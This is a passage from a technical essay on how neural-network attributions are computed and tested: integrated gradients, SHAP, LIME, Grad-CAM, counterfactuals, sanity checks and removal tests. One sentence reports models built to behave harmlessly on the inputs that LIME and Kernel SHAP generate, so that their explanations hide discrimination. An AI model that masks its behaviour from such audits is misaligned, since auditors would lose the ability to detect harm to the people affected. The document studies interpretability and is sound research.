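These scores add up to 1, the difference between the alarm's output and its output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds because each small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over the inputs, of slope times distance moved, and these changes add up to the total change.

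Completeness can also be used to check the calculation, since a computer can sample the path at only a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although a translation network required 100 to 1,000. With 20 evenly spaced points for the alarm, only six fall on the rising part, and the scores are 0.3 and 0.6. They total 0.9, so 20 points are too few. With 300 points, the total is 0.99.

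The result describes an imagined rise in which smoke and heat increase at the same pace, but the network computed its output once, at (1, 1).

Such scores can still reveal real faults. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. They examined the network's architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds had identical effects. Scores for another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, showed that it treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

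### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn something together might divide it. Attribution methods treat the features as the players and the output as the earnings. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the features in the set *S* are present, and let *n* be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature *i* is a weighted sum over all sets *S* that do not contain it:

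score of *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. One can get the same result by adding the features one at a time, noting how much each addition changes the output, and averaging over all orders. The alarm has two orders. In each, the first feature added raises the level from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so smoke and heat average 1/2 each.

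The calculation uses the alarm's level only at the four combinations of 0 and 1, where the two sensors are interchangeable. The Shapley values therefore do not reflect the double weight on heat.

A network with *n* features has 2ⁿ sets of features to evaluate, or more than a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Programs usually sample feature orders or sets at random, although the TreeSHAP algorithm can calculate exact values quickly for models built from decision trees.

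*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the most widely known version, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP measures its scores from the model's average output instead of its output at one fixed baseline. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its difference from its average. If each extra centimetre of height adds 0.9 kg to predicted body weight, someone 10 cm taller than average gets a score of 9 kg for height.

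### What the axioms settle

Supporters of both methods appeal to axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline both satisfy the following:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores 0 |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores |
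| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines score the same |
| Implementation invariance | Models with the same output for every input get the same scores |

Shapley proved that only his values satisfy the first four axioms when features are either present or absent. The alarm shows why, because its level for on-off readings is the sum of three terms: 1 if smoke is on, 1 if heat is on, and −1 if both are on. By the dummy and completeness axioms, smoke gets the whole first term and heat gets the whole second. By symmetry, each gets half of the third, or −1/2. By linearity, we can add these parts, so each sensor gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

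Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different set of axioms. Besides completeness, they require that features missing from the input score 0 and that scores be consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every on-off combination, that feature's score must not fall.

Integrated gradients violates consistency. If the weight on heat drops from 2 to 1, the alarm still gives the same level in all four on-off combinations, but integrated gradients raises smoke's score from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers heat's from 2/3 to 1/2. Whether that is a defect depends on the question. Someone who cares about gradual changes in the readings would want the scores to respond to the new weight.

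For models with smooth or piecewise smooth outputs, Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight-line path from the baseline to the input because it is the only single path that always respects symmetry. Any path gives scores that satisfy completeness, but a path that raises smoke first and heat second gives (1, 0), and the reverse gives (0, 1). They acknowledge that averaging over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, and the Shapley value is such an average.

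To show how integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ, they use min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). The first input is always the smaller one on the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3), so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. They consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

Implementation invariance is the most debatable of the axioms. Consider two networks:

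max(0, max(0, *x*₁) − 1 − max(0, *x*₂))

max(0, max(0, *x*₁ − 1) − max(0, *x*₂))

The two networks give equal outputs for every input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through the layers using differences from the baseline, gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as satisfying the axiom and DeepLIFT as not satisfying it.

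The axiom makes sense if faithfulness concerns only how outputs depend on inputs. Anyone who also wants to know how the network computes its outputs has no reason to accept it. However, DeepLIFT's sensitivity to the network's layout doesn't prove that it describes that layout correctly.

### Local linear surrogates

To fit a local surrogate, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the ability to run the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following procedure. The program represents the input as a list of parts that are present, such as words or image regions. It then creates many variations by removing random parts, runs the network on each, and gives more weight to variations that are closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear formula *g* with a small number of non-zero weights by minimizing

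Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²)

where *z* is a variation, *D* its distance from the original and σ the width of the neighbourhood. The weights in *g* are the attributions.

If all four on-off combinations of the alarm's readings count equally, the best linear formula is 0.25 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. It gives 1.25 at (1, 1), where the level is 1, its maximum, and it is off by 0.25 at the other three combinations too. The weights fairly summarize the average effect of switching each sensor on, but completeness fails because the formula does not match the output it is supposed to explain.

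Counting nearby variations more heavily changes the sensors' weights. If *D* is the ordinary distance between the on-off readings, both weights drop from 0.5 to 0.27 when σ is 1, and to 0.02 when σ is 0.5. In a narrow neighbourhood LIME nearly reproduces the zeros of leave-one-out, and in a wide one it gives both sensors substantial credit. This illustrates the complaint by Moshkovitz and colleagues that nobody has said what the choice of neighbourhood is supposed to control.

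Lundberg and Lee derived a way to weight the variations so that the linear fit produces Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP. The weights are infinite for the variation with every feature present and the one with none, so the formula has to be exact at both. For the alarm, the result is 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, which is right at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but gives 0.5 instead of 1 when a single sensor is on. These coefficients equal those of the unweighted fit because there are only two features. With three sensors, any one of which can raise the level from 0 to 1, the Shapley values are 1/3 each, while the unweighted fit gives each sensor 1/4.

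Ribeiro and colleagues note that people can measure how closely the surrogate matches the network on the sampled variations and report this along with the weights. They also note that a list of regions can't express some reasons, such as a sepia tone that leads a network to classify photographs as "retro".

In one of their examples, a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right on 94% of new messages, but LIME gave high weights to words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone could check these counts without relying on the surrogate, so the weights and counts together are better evidence about the classifier than the weights alone.

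### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Convolutional networks, often used for images, slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the filter responded. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) build their heatmaps from the last layer of these maps. They expect this layer to respond to parts of objects while still preserving their locations.

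Let *y* be the final score for a class before softmax, and let *A*ₖ be the *k*-th feature map. Grad-CAM first calculates a weight for each map and then combines the maps:

αₖ = average of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ over all grid positions

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ)

Suppose one map has an activation of 2 at the top left, where there is fur, and another has an activation of 4 at the bottom right, where there is snow. If the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is 1 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right. The last step replaces the −1 with 0, so the heatmap shows the fur and leaves the snow blank. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values to show only what supports the class. Without this step, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted other objects too. The heatmap doesn't show whether a blank region was irrelevant or counted against the class.

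The averaging can also hide positions that affect the score. If a map has activations of 3 and 1 at two positions where the slopes are 1 and −1, the average slope is 0 and the whole map drops out of the explanation, even though both positions affect the score. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying slopes and activations position by position.

A Grad-CAM heatmap scores locations in a late layer, and software then enlarges it to cover the photograph. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, that layer had a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of pixels. The heatmap's values don't add up to the class score. Grad-CAM is faster than occlusion because it requires one run of the network and part of a backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for every position of the patch. The two methods marked similar regions in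 Selvaraju and colleagues' example photograph of a cat and a dog.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input instead of a score for each feature. If the decision flips when the output falls to 0.5, the task is to find the input *x*\* that minimizes

distance(*x*, *x*\*), subject to *f*(*x*\*) ≤ 0.5

For the alarm, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ has to fall from 3 to 0.5. The smallest change in ordinary (Euclidean) distance reduces heat twice as much as smoke, because heat has twice the weight. It leads to (0.5, 0), where the smoke reading is halved, there is no heat, and the level is 0.5. Running the network once on this input confirms the result. The result also shows that both readings have to fall, which leave-one-out did not show.

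Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance. If a change in the heat reading counts ten times as much as before, perhaps because someone recorded heat in different units, the nearest possible readings are (0, 0.25). The answer is then to remove all the smoke and three quarters of the heat, instead of all the heat and half the smoke. Both changes bring the level to exactly 0.5. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant could get different advice from the same model, depending on how the lender weighs a year of employment against a thousand dollars of income.

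The smallest change to an image that would alter a network's output may be one of the invisible alterations that make networks misclassify photographs. Such a change is a correct counterfactual, but it may be useless as an explanation. Methods for producing readable counterfactuals therefore add conditions, such as changing few features or staying close to real examples.

### How the methods are related

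*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many variations on these methods into seven families by formula: modified gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, layer-by-layer propagation, removal of features, searches for the most influential subset of features, local surrogates, and attention weights. The last family includes heatmaps like those Poplin's team made from retinal photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues object that attention weights only partly explain an output when the input can also affect it by other routes.

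The seven families have different formulas but much in common. According to Deng and colleagues, 14 popular methods can be written as different ways of distributing the effects that features have alone and the effects that arise from features together. With on-off readings, each of the alarm's sensors has an effect of 1 alone, and their joint effect is −1 because the level cannot go above 1. Leave-one-out assigns the full −1 to each sensor, so each scores 0. Shapley values assign half of it to each, so each scores 1/2. For the alarm that multiplies its readings, the individual effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1, so leave-one-out gives each sensor 1 and Shapley values give each 1/2.

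When two features affect an output jointly, nothing inside the network determines how to divide that effect between them. A list with one score per feature has no separate place for the joint effect, so some methods also score pairs of features. This makes the list much longer, since a hundred features have 4,950 pairs.

Sarpong and Commey, who searched the literature up to April 2025, organize the field by the choices that each method requires, such as what counts as an absent feature, which reference to use, which path to follow, which variations count as nearby, and what quantity a layer-by-layer method must preserve. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They consider attribution for large language models largely unsolved, because the same prompt can produce different answers, calculating gradients for such large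 models takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear whether the features should be parts of words, whole words, passages or documents.

### Choosing the baseline

If the alarm's baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (0, 0). The smoke reading doesn't change along the path, so its score is 0. The heat reading rises from 0 to 1, but the level is already 1 and stays there, so its score is also 0. Completeness still holds, since 1 − 1 = 0. These scores are correct for this baseline, because adding heat makes no difference in a room already full of smoke, but someone who didn't know the baseline could conclude that neither sensor affects the alarm.

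Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. They also want the baseline to contain no signal. Otherwise, one could use a photograph of a microscope, altered very slightly so that the network's output for "elephant" is zero, and the scores would partly reflect the microscope. They suggest a black image for photographs and, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word, even though this doesn't correspond to any possible sentence.

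With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, however much the network depends on it, because the formula multiplies each average slope by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. A dog's black nose could be decisive and still score 0. Sarpong and Commey call a baseline of zeros almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred version of the photograph or an average image. But the average of a large collection of photographs is a uniform grey, so grey pixels would score 0 instead. Any single-colour baseline has this problem with pixels of its own colour, and a blurred photograph has it with areas that blurring does not change.

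Another approach averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. If half the baselines for the alarm are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0), the average scores are 1/6 for smoke and 1/3 for heat. They add up to 0.5, the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. This avoids relying on a single arbitrary baseline, but one must still choose which population to draw the baselines from, much like the lender choosing between applicants who barely passed and all applicants.

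The choice of baseline affects what specialists would conclude. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic damage in retinal photographs. The edges of lesions received positive scores and their interiors negative ones, and the researchers inferred that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. But the scores explain why the network's output for the photograph differs from its output for a black image. An eye doctor would more naturally compare the photograph with a healthy retina, and the edges and interiors might not keep their signs in that comparison.

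Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a problem only if researchers don't report which one they used, or if they present the result as the only correct one. This is mathematically right, but it doesn't help a reader who knows which baseline was used and can't tell whether it suits their question.

### Inputs that never occur

Removing a feature usually creates an input unlike anything in the training data. For example, it might produce a photograph with a grey hole in it, or a 22-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of work experience. The network wasn't trained on inputs like these, so its outputs for them are largely arbitrary.

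Suppose the smoke and heat readings were always equal in the data that trained the alarm. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occurred, and training would not have ruled out a network that gives a level of 0 at (1, 0). Such a network could match the original alarm on every realistic input. But its Shapley values would be (0, 1) instead of (1/2, 1/2), because smoke adds nothing in either order. Both sets of scores describe their networks correctly, but they partly describe behaviour that would never occur in use.

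Sundararajan and colleagues say that integrated gradients is less exposed to this problem. They suspect that Shapley values are affected more because they mix some features of the input with others from the baseline. In the alarm example, every point on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a realistic input. But the slopes along the path measure what happens when one reading changes and the other does not, which also never occurs in the data. For photographs, the path from a black image passes through very dark versions of the picture that the network may never have encountered.

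Deng and colleagues distinguish three ways to replace a missing feature: with a fixed value, with values drawn from the data regardless of the other features, or with values drawn from cases that match the input on its other features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the third method, but to make the calculation practical, their main approximations assume that the features are independent, which amounts to using the second.

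Matching values can give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose a simpler alarm's level is just the smoke reading, and half the training cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). If the method draws the missing reading independently of the other, the SHAP values at (1, 1) are 0.5 for smoke and 0 for heat. If it draws matching values, a heat reading of 1 implies a smoke reading of 1, so either reading alone is enough to predict a level of 1. Each then gets 0.25, even though the alarm isn't connected to the heat sensor. The value for heat correctly reflects that the heat reading is informative about the level, but it is a poor description of how the alarm works.

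Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which approach to use. Janzing and colleagues recommend ignoring the other features in almost all cases, arguing that using matching values confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer matching values in risk management, because the other approach tests the model on cases that never arise. Janzing and colleagues' recommendation seems better for finding out what a model uses, as the heat sensor example shows, but some of the evidence then comes from artificial inputs.

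Frye and colleagues instead use a second model, trained on the data, to fill in missing features realistically, and others have done the same for hidden parts of photographs. The explanation then also depends on the second model. If that model has learned that dogs usually stand on grass, it may replace a hidden patch of snow with grass, and the change in output will reflect the new grass as much as the missing snow.

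Counterfactuals have the same problem. If the two readings are always equal in practice, (0.5, 0) is artificial, and the nearest realistic input with a level of 0.5 is (1/6, 1/6).

A developer can also exploit artificial inputs to hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey report that Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved harmlessly on the kind of variations that LIME and Kernel SHAP create, so the explanations looked harmless too.

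## Testing whether an explanation depends on the network

Anyone can check an explanation of the fire alarm against the alarm's formula, but there is nothing comparable for a network with millions of parameters. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a network that labels a photograph "bird". If a heatmap marks the background, nobody can tell from the heatmap alone whether the network relied on the background, or relied on the bird and the explanation method failed. A heatmap that marks the bird has the same problem, because the network may have used the background and the method may have missed it.

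Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic ways of evaluating explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Because there is no known correct explanation to compare against, the best-known tests of faithfulness involve changing something and working out beforehand how the change should affect a faithful explanation. Researchers have changed the network's weights, the image, the way the network is written down, and the data it learns from.

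### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so at a minimum, an explanation of that learning should change a lot when the weights are replaced with random numbers. They made heatmaps for a trained network, randomized its weights, made new heatmaps for the same images and compared the two sets.

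Their largest network was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, which had the right class among its five highest scores 93.9% of the time. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, starting next to the output and working back toward the input until no learned weights remained. In another version of the test, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

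"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares heatmaps in four ways. The first two use Spearman rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, to measure how closely two heatmaps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two heatmaps by their average, their variation and how far they vary together. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in each heatmap.

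The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and data set, with heatmaps that stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM heatmap.

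Integrated gradients, and the simpler method of multiplying each slope by the pixel's value, had mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after many steps of randomization, and the heatmaps stayed similar by SSIM and by the rank correlation of their absolute values. The rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

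A four-pixel example shows how this happens. Suppose the pixel values are 0, 0, 1 and 4, and the trained network's slopes are 2, −1, 1 and 1. Multiplying each value by its slope gives scores of 0, 0, 1 and 4. If the randomized network's slopes are −1, 3, 1 and −1, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and −4. The two heatmaps are identical if signs are ignored, with a rank correlation of 1, but the correlation falls to −1/3 when signs are kept. The image supplies most of the pattern, so a viewer who sees only the brightness of each heatmap pixel will notice no difference. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop for integrated gradients on an Inception network, where the correlation was close to zero once the last layer was random.

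Even Grad-CAM's passing result depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its heatmaps for Inception v3 changed about as little after randomization as those of the two methods that failed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such networks can only guess the labels of new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM gave clearly different heatmaps for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels. Guided Backprop's heatmaps changed too, but for a handwritten 0 they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone could easily have mistaken them for explanations of a network that had learned to recognize digits.

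Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed to edge detectors, simple programs that trace the outlines in a photograph without using a network. The two produce very similar pictures, perhaps partly because of the structure of convolutional networks. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer and one 3 × 3 filter, where a pixel's slope depends only on which positions around it activate the filter. That pattern is the same throughout an evenly coloured area, so every pixel there gets the same slope. The pattern changes at an outline, so the outline appears in the heatmap even if the filter's weights are random. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

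### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images could have produced these failures. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on an empty background. A heatmap for the trained network should mark the digit, but an untrained network may well respond to the digit too, since there is nothing else to respond to. The two heatmaps could then be similar and both be right. ImageNet photographs may cause a milder version of the problem because they usually have one object near the centre.

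They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to treat the image differently from a random network. For one task, they took half the digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to detect the deletion. For another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. They also placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

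Guided Backprop passed on these tasks. Its heatmaps marked the shape for one network and the digit for the other. In the espresso example they marked only the espresso, while the heatmaps for a random network covered both photographs. The plain gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backprop, and that a version without the confounding may be so easy that it cannot distinguish between the methods.

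Their evidence consists of example heatmaps judged by eye, which is less of a weakness here than usual because they knew which object the network needed. But the examples show only that Guided Backprop can respond to a network's training when the task forces a large difference. In ordinary photographs with one object, where people mostly use it, its heatmaps may still reveal little about the particular network.

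Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure and to the order of randomization. For two patches *A* and *B* taken from the same place in two heatmaps, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a constant. If the patches vary independently, the covariance is 0 and the factor is small. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. A "method" that filled each heatmap with fresh random numbers would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so some of the gradient's success may come from its noisiness rather than from any link to the weights.

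Their other objection is that randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of the image network VGG-16, randomized the rest and made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the final score back through the layers. The heatmaps still marked a hat and the outline of a fish as relevant, and grass and the surface of a lake as irrelevant. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomizing some layers barely changed the final scores, so there was little change for an explanation to reflect.

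This is a sound objection to demanding that heatmaps change completely after the first few steps, but it is weaker once the randomization reaches the lowest layer and no learned weights are left. Guided Backprop's heatmaps still had not changed at that point, so the method could be defended only by an argument like Yona and Greenfeld's, that the random network responds to the same object.

In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), Hedström and colleagues propose two changes to fix the test. The first averages over many samples so that noise affects the result less. The second randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, instead of how similar it stays. They report that both changes make the test more reliable, and they describe the same changes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). An advantage of the second is that random numbers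 and the output of an edge detector would both fail, because neither becomes more complex when the network is randomized. However, a random network does not necessarily depend on its input in a more complicated way than a trained one. If the trained network already uses the whole image, a faithful explanation might not become more complex either, and would then fail the test.

### How the similarity measure decides the result

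*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) gives a recent example of how much the measure matters. Angelakis randomized all the weights of a small classifier for medical images and compared heatmaps for 28 examples per method. The methods included a heatmap built into the classifier and RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and scores each region by the classifier's outputs when that region is visible.

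| Heatmap | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Built-in | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two heatmaps, treating each as a vector. By this measure, RISE's heatmaps hardly changed when the network lost everything it had learned. But only 9.6% of the regions that RISE had ranked in the top tenth stayed there, about what two unrelated rankings would give. Integrated gradients changed the most by cosine similarity and the least of these four by overlap.

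This is because cosine similarity is high for any two smooth heatmaps without negative values. The scores 10, 11, 12 and the scores 12, 11, 10 have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the regions in opposite orders. Angelakis rightly warns against relying on cosine similarity alone. He also calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method under every measure he used, but the overlap figures contradict this. With 28 examples per method, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

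*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) likewise found that heatmaps from before and after randomization were more similar when measured by ordinary (Pearson) correlation than by rank correlation. The result also depends on which layers are randomized. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains why a network places two pictures near each other or far apart, randomizing one particular layer alone left a correlation of 0.92 between the old and new heatmaps. Randomizing the layers cumulatively, from either end, gave correlations between −0.24 and 0.30. These figures come from a single pair of pictures, a bee and a fly, but for that pair, testing only the one layer would have led to a different conclusion.

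### Hiding the parts that an explanation marks

Removal tests change the image and keep the network fixed. If a heatmap ranks regions correctly, hiding the highest-ranked ones first should make the network's score fall quickly. The deletion test hides regions in that order and plots the score after each step. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds regions in the same order, so the score should rise quickly if the ranking is correct.

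Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog in the snow a score of 0.9 for "dog", and an explanation ranks the head as most important, then the body, then the snow. Hiding the regions in that order might lower the score to 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The usual summary is the area under the curve of score against the fraction of regions hidden, which is 0.32 here. If another explanation ranks the snow first, then the body, then the head, the scores might be 0.85, 0.6 and 0, giving an area of 0.63. A smaller area is better in this deletion test, so the first explanation does better. The test uses only the order of the regions, so two explanations with the same ranking get the same result even if one gives the head 51% of the credit and the other gives it 99%.

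Angelakis ran both tests on 1,200 explanations per method, with random scores as a control:

| Heatmap | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.388 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.364 |
| Random scores | 0.376 | 0.376 |

Grad-CAM did better than random scores on deletion and worse on insertion. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports a similar conflict for VGG-16 between selectivity and pixel flipping, two measures that hide parts of an image in order of importance. Random scores did better than integrated gradients on selectivity (3.57 against 4.84, lower is better) and worse on pixel flipping (0.203 against 0.262, higher is better). One version of Guided Backprop did better than integrated gradients on both.

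The fire alarm shows one way that random scores can do as well as any other explanation. With both sensors at 1, deleting either reading first leaves the level at 1, and deleting the other brings it to 0. Every explanation, including a random one, therefore gets the same curve. Much the same happens with a photograph in which several regions are each enough for the classification.

Occlusion has an advantage in removal tests because it also works by hiding regions. In Angelakis's comparison, it did better than integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE on both deletion and insertion. That result is partly a check that occlusion does what its formula states, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

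### Retraining after removal

Painting over regions also produces pictures unlike those in the training data. A method can therefore do well just because its heatmaps lead to especially strange pictures, even if the hidden pixels did not contain the evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) responded with a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They remove the pixels that a method ranks highest from both the training and test images, then train new networks on the altered images. Because the new networks are trained on images with holes, the holes in the test images are no longer unusual inputs. If accuracy still drops sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

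*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) used ROAR on two methods that explain a classifier by learning which parts of an image to mask. Accuracy fell steeply as more pixels were removed, which the paper reports as a pass.

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but it introduces a second network. Suppose metal markers are common in the training data of the earlier network, which reported a fracture because of a marker on the X-ray plate. A faithful heatmap highlights the marker. Without retraining, hiding the marker makes the network's score collapse, which correctly supports the heatmap. But if someone removes the marker from every image and retrains, the new network can learn to use the bones instead and may be almost as accurate. The heatmap then fails the test, even though it was faithful to the original network.

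An unfaithful method can also pass. If it outlines the main object in every photograph, removing that object takes away most of the information about the class, and any new network will do badly. The shape of the hole can also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped hole still suggests a dog. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the marked pixels contain, rather than what the original network used.

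### Rewriting the network without changing its outputs

Randomization tests check whether an explanation changes when the network changes. One can also change something irrelevant and check whether the explanation stays the same. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add a constant to every input and adjust the first layer's biases to cancel it. The outputs stay the same, but several methods give different heatmaps.

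Suppose an engineer decides to record the fire alarm's readings from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. With *z* for the new readings, the alarm becomes

*f*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = 1 − max(0, 4 − *z*₁ − 2*z*₂)

When the old readings are 0.2 for smoke and 0.1 for heat, the new readings are 1.2 and 1.1, and the level is 0.4 in both versions. The slopes are 1 for smoke and 2 for heat in both versions, so the gradient passes. Multiplying each slope by its reading gives 0.2 for both sensors in the old version, but 1.2 for smoke and 2.2 for heat in the new one. Heat now seems nearly twice as important as smoke, only because the readings are recorded differently.

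Integrated gradients gives the same unequal scores if the baseline stays at (0, 0), which in the new version stands for readings lower than the sensors can produce. Moving the baseline to (1, 1) returns the scores to 0.2 each, so the method passes the test only if the user makes that change.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, leaves the inputs alone and rewrites the parameters. As with the staircase network, one can double the numbers inside the original alarm's hidden unit and halve the weight on its output:

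*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 − 0.5 × max(0, 2 − 2*x*₁ − 4*x*₂)

The level is the same for all readings, and so are the slopes for smoke and heat. But the slope for the weight on the hidden unit's output has doubled, and the slopes for the weights on the two readings have halved. Judging which weights matter by the size of their slopes would therefore give a different answer for the same alarm.

Kim applies this to attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how much each word draws on the others. Two groups of weights in each head affect the result only through their product, so multiplying one group by a number and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Kim proves that, under mild conditions, a suitable choice of these numbers can put the heads in any order of importance. In 66 comparisons on language tasks, the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and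 after rescaling was one in three.

This can matter in practice because engineers use such rankings to prune networks, deleting the parts that seem least important. In the most extreme of 14 pruning experiments, Kim pruned 22 heads from each of two versions of a network that judges whether a text is favourable. The versions made identical predictions before pruning, and the two lists of heads differed in only four places. After pruning, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, close to guessing. Deleting each head in turn and measuring the effect on the output led to the same pruning decisions for both versions in every experiment.

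This problem does not affect heatmaps over the input. Kim points out that rewriting the parameters cannot change gradients with respect to the input, so the result affects scores for a network's internal parts. The result is also harder to dismiss than DeepLIFT's sensitivity to a network's layout, because a rescaled head attends to the same words and passes on the same output, differing only in its units.

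### Planting a cause

A more direct way to get a known correct answer to check explanations against is to train a network to rely on a chosen feature. Yona and Greenfeld did this by training one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Researchers can also plant a shortcut, for instance by putting a small tag on every training image of one class. They can then add the tag to other images and confirm that the network assigns them to that class.

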